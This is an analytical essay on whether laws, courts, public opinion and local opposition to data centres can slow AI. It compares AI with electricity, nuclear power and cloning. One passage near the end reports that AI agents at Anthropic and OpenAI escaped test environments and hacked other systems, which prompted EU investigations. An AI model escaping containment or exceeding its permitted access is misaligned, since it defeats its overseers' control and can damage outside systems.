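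### Electricity, nuclear power and cloning

Electric power is the standard example of delayed adoption. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Most owners already had working steam engines and switched only as the old equipment wore out, so the delay ended without any political decision.

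In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that laws, customs and institutions usually take years to adapt to new inventions. He called this delay "cultural lag". One of his examples was factory accidents. Machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but an injured worker generally had to sue the employer and prove that the employer was at fault. Most states began to require compensation regardless of fault only in the 1910s, about forty years later.

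Factory machinery kept spreading throughout those forty years, so slow institutions don't always slow a technology. They delay restrictions as well as the benefits that depend on new rules.

Countries have steered nuclear power in different directions. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but none for three decades after 1978, and they cancelled about half of the roughly 250 they had ordered since the 1950s. France began a large building programme in 1974 and was getting about three quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990, while the American share settled at about a fifth. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, when China was building more than twenty.

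Politics only partly explains why American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed. Protests and stricter safety rules raised costs, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, but orders had already collapsed by then, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became more expensive. Other countries did not make up for all the reactors that Americans didn't build. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9 per cent.

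Human reproductive cloning is the clearest example of a technology that societies have rejected for decades. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, 19 European countries signed a protocol against cloning human beings, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. The United States has never passed a federal ban, yet almost thirty years after Dolly was announced, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

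The refusal to clone humans has been easy to keep. Cloning is dangerous for the child. Chinese researchers who announced two cloned monkeys in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos to get them. Few people want a clone, couples who can't conceive have other treatments, and no company or army would gain much from breaking the ban. One determined researcher was enough to break a similar taboo later that year. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

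AI lacks the features that made cloning easy to refuse. Many people want it, and companies and armies expect large advantages from it. Societies therefore seem unlikely to refuse AI as a whole for long, although they could still refuse particular uses or the data centers it needs.

### Opposition to data centres

The strongest resistance to AI so far has been to data centres. The Economist reported in June 2026 that local opposition had led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of the year, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years (cited by Cunningham and colleagues).

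Other counts are larger because they include delays. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the same three months. The tracker's second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives a separate count by the firm Relae of 16 projects, worth $64 billion, stopped in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Because the definitions differ, these figures don't form a single trend.

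Voters and state governments then went further. In July New York's governor announced the country's first statewide pause on new large data centres, to last up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). On 3 November voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, 2026). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. On the same day Texans elected as governor Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium". *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of America's planned AI construction is in Texas.

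Courts have mostly let local restrictions on data centres stand. In October, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the village of Lordstown, which has a data centre moratorium, didn't have to review plans from a developer that had bought industrial land there for a data centre (Marietta Times, 2026, *Village with data center moratorium won’t have to consider site plan*). Ohio has more than 100 such moratoria. A Wisconsin judge upheld a rule in Port Washington that requires voters to approve future development projects (Miston, 2026, *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*). In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium but left the company free to sue again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

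A court in Imperial County, California, ruled against an emergency moratorium on data centers because it found too little evidence of the current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare that such a moratorium requires (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Local governments may therefore find it easier to defend an ordinary zoning rule than an emergency moratorium.

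### Whether the projects stopped or moved

Some of these projects have moved. The newsletter essay *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes an example from Boulder City, Nevada. In May the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city.

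The move may not have worked. In September a federal administrative court temporarily revoked the authorisation for what appears to be the same project, a data centre on public land near Boulder City (Solis, 2026, *Federal judge halts data center construction on Nevada public land*). In November the city's voters voted against allowing data centres in another area.

Data centre developers can build elsewhere. Kump reports that the Bureau of Land Management is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres in six western states. West Virginia exempts certified data centres from local rules on zoning and noise, so a town there couldn't copy Ohio's bans. Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a site in a poor part of Louisiana, which changed its zoning rules and taxes to attract the company. After the Texas election, an industry group said its members would keep building, and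 President Trump said he would work with states that wanted the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

A local vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Many cancelled projects might never have opened anyway. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data centre operators, says that cancellations usually come while developers are still buying land or seeking permission. Gizmodo reports that a former director of energy strategy at Meta told the news site Heatmap he expected only about 10 per cent of current projects to be completed. If he is right, a count of cancelled plans greatly exaggerates the loss of computing power. New York's pause also has little effect on the industry, because the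 state had attracted few of the largest data centres.

But some large plans have ended. Both developers abandoned Digital Gateway, a Virginia project they had promoted as the world's largest data centre campus, according to ServerNews' *Ещё один ИИ ЦОД, претендовавший на звание самого крупного в мире* (2026). Developers may also have fewer places left to build. Kump cites an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that about 40 per cent of planned American capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction.

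This could slow AI, though the size of the effect can only be estimated roughly. If 40 per cent of one year's new AI chips had nowhere to be installed, the world's stock in use would grow about 2.4-fold that year instead of 3.3-fold. If growth then returned to normal, the stock would stay about three months behind the old trend. If the same shortfall occurred every year, a hundredfold increase would take 5.3 years instead of 3.9. Both figures overstate the effect, because many chips go to other countries and some of the American projects would move.

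Opposition could still matter more when combined with shortages. In June, *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cited an estimate that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late, partly because of public resistance and partly because developers had trouble getting electricity.

### Laws that limit or steer AI

Most new AI laws and agreements control where and how people use AI, not how capable it becomes.

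| Measure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Utah's prescribing pilot | Deployment, through a short list of drugs and staged checks by doctors |
| The EU's AI Act | Deployment in Europe, and possibly some testing inside companies |
| China's draft export controls | Deployment abroad, but not at home |
| The White House Accord | Neither capability nor deployment |

A pilot in Utah lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks only a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The system can prescribe only a few treatments, all applied to the skin.

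The staged approach will find common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If an error affected one patient in 1,000, the first 500 cases would have only about a 39 per cent chance of including an affected patient. Regulators would need about 3,000 cases to raise that chance to 95 per cent. This is a good reason to begin with acne creams, since a rare mistake with a stronger drug could kill someone. It also means that AI will reach low-risk areas of medicine first, even if it is equally good at the others.

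The European Union can impose heavier penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Three per cent is about eleven days' revenue. A company that expected to gain much more by breaking the rules might pay the fine, so the power to keep a model off the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

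China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model overseas but not using it through a website or an app. It would also exempt technology that is already public. The controls would affect who can possess Chinese technology, but they wouldn't stop Chinese companies from improving it.

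The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments don't limit what the companies can build or sell, but they could have some legal effect, because American courts can treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what a careful company would do.

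Limits on deployment can also slow the development of new models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress still depends on more computing power, even small obstacles to selling AI would reduce the revenue that pays for that computing power. The effect may be weak for now, since AI companies get most of their money from investors rather than customers. But investors fund these companies because they expect future sales, so a ban in a large market could reduce both revenue and investment.

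### Where people want a human

Laws depend partly on what the public will accept, and people don't always choose the most accurate adviser. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26 per cent when a computer would. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in a computer's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it has done better than a human forecaster.

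Distrust of this kind may fade as people gain experience with AI, but a preference for human company or judgement may persist. Since the late 1990s, computers have played better chess than any human, yet people still watch human tournaments. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about two thirds of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in developing medicines, while 73 per cent thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

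If people insist on human judges, nurses and teachers, those jobs will still limit economic growth however capable AI becomes. But this preference wouldn't slow AI research, because few people care whether a human or a machine wrote the training code.

Polls in 2026 showed strong opposition to data centres. In an Associated Press survey that Kump cites, about three in four voters opposed having a data centre in their own community. In Ohio, 71 per cent of people favoured a temporary ban on building new ones (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). By June there were 833 opposition groups in 49 states, twice as many as before (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*).

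These polls are only indirect evidence of support for slowing AI. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still object to noise, higher electricity bills or the use of local water. The Uptime Institute cites a poll in which support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills. But Fortune (2026) cites a report that only 8 per cent of opponents live near a data centre, so many must have wider concerns.

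An earlier survey asked about AI more directly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, reported that 64 per cent of Americans wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute has an interest in this result, and people may give such answers without caring enough to change how they vote. They have changed how they vote over data centres, probably because the drawbacks are visible locally and a council can refuse permission to build.

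### The dispute over handing decisions to machines

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should let AI decide. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

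Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

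The distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for many decisions taken together. A hospital might let AI prescribe acne cream, then antibiotics, then choose which patients to treat first. Each step is a task, yet by the end AI would be deciding who gets care. People could hand over a great deal of power this way without voting to do so. The dispute at least shows that company leaders think it unwise to support such a handover in public, although each also has a commercial reason to look more trustworthy than a rival.

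### The argument from competition

Many people who expect rapid progress think laws and public opinion won't stop it, because anyone who slows down will lose to someone who doesn't. A company that delays a better model may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival. A country that restricts AI may fall behind in science, industry and weapons. Opponents of data centre bans already argue that the bans help China.

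International agreements to restrain a technology can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. AI could be harder to control, because a civilian laboratory and an army can use the same model. An agreement would also work only if almost every leading developer complied. If each of six companies had an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all six would comply is only 53 per cent.

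People also use AI in spite of rules. More than a billion people now use it, and a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78 per cent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. In 2023, Italy's data protection regulator forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator.

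AI companies can use a new model to write code and run experiments without selling it to anyone, and without waiting for patients to trust it, schools to adopt it or voters to approve it. If recursive self-improvement is possible with the chips that companies already have, it could go a long way before most people noticed. Public resistance would then slow the effects of an intelligence explosion much more than the explosion itself.

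This is a strong argument against expecting culture alone to stop AI research, but the research could still be controlled. The companies' choices aren't really independent, since each would find it easier to slow down if the others did too and inspectors could check. Training a leading model also takes a huge number of chips, which depend on a few manufacturers, and data centres that are hard to hide. A government could cut the electricity to a data centre much more easily than it could keep programmers away from a website, which Italy could not do for long.

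### Limits that could reach AI research

A limit on computing power would affect research most directly. Local opposition to data centres already limits computing power slightly, though not by design, and developers can often build elsewhere. A national limit on new data centres would do more, especially if software progress depends on ever larger training runs. It would do less to stop companies from improving their software with the chips they already have.

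Rules on companies' internal use of AI could also apply to that kind of research. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps in December, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). If the Commission disagreed and the courts supported it, companies might have to meet legal standards before using a powerful model, even inside their own laboratories.

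Such incidents also weaken the claim that internal research needs no public consent. It needs little consent while its effects stay inside the company, but public opinion could change quickly if an escaped agent damaged a bank or a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration had favoured light regulation, but that its reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model makes political barriers look more important.

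Whether such rules matter may depend on when they take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce it on general-purpose models more than five years later. If the length of the tasks AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a law that took two years to write would apply to very different machines from those that existed when drafting began. Governments can act much faster when they only have to stop something. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT within days, and New York's governor chose an executive order because it could take effect as soon as she signed it.
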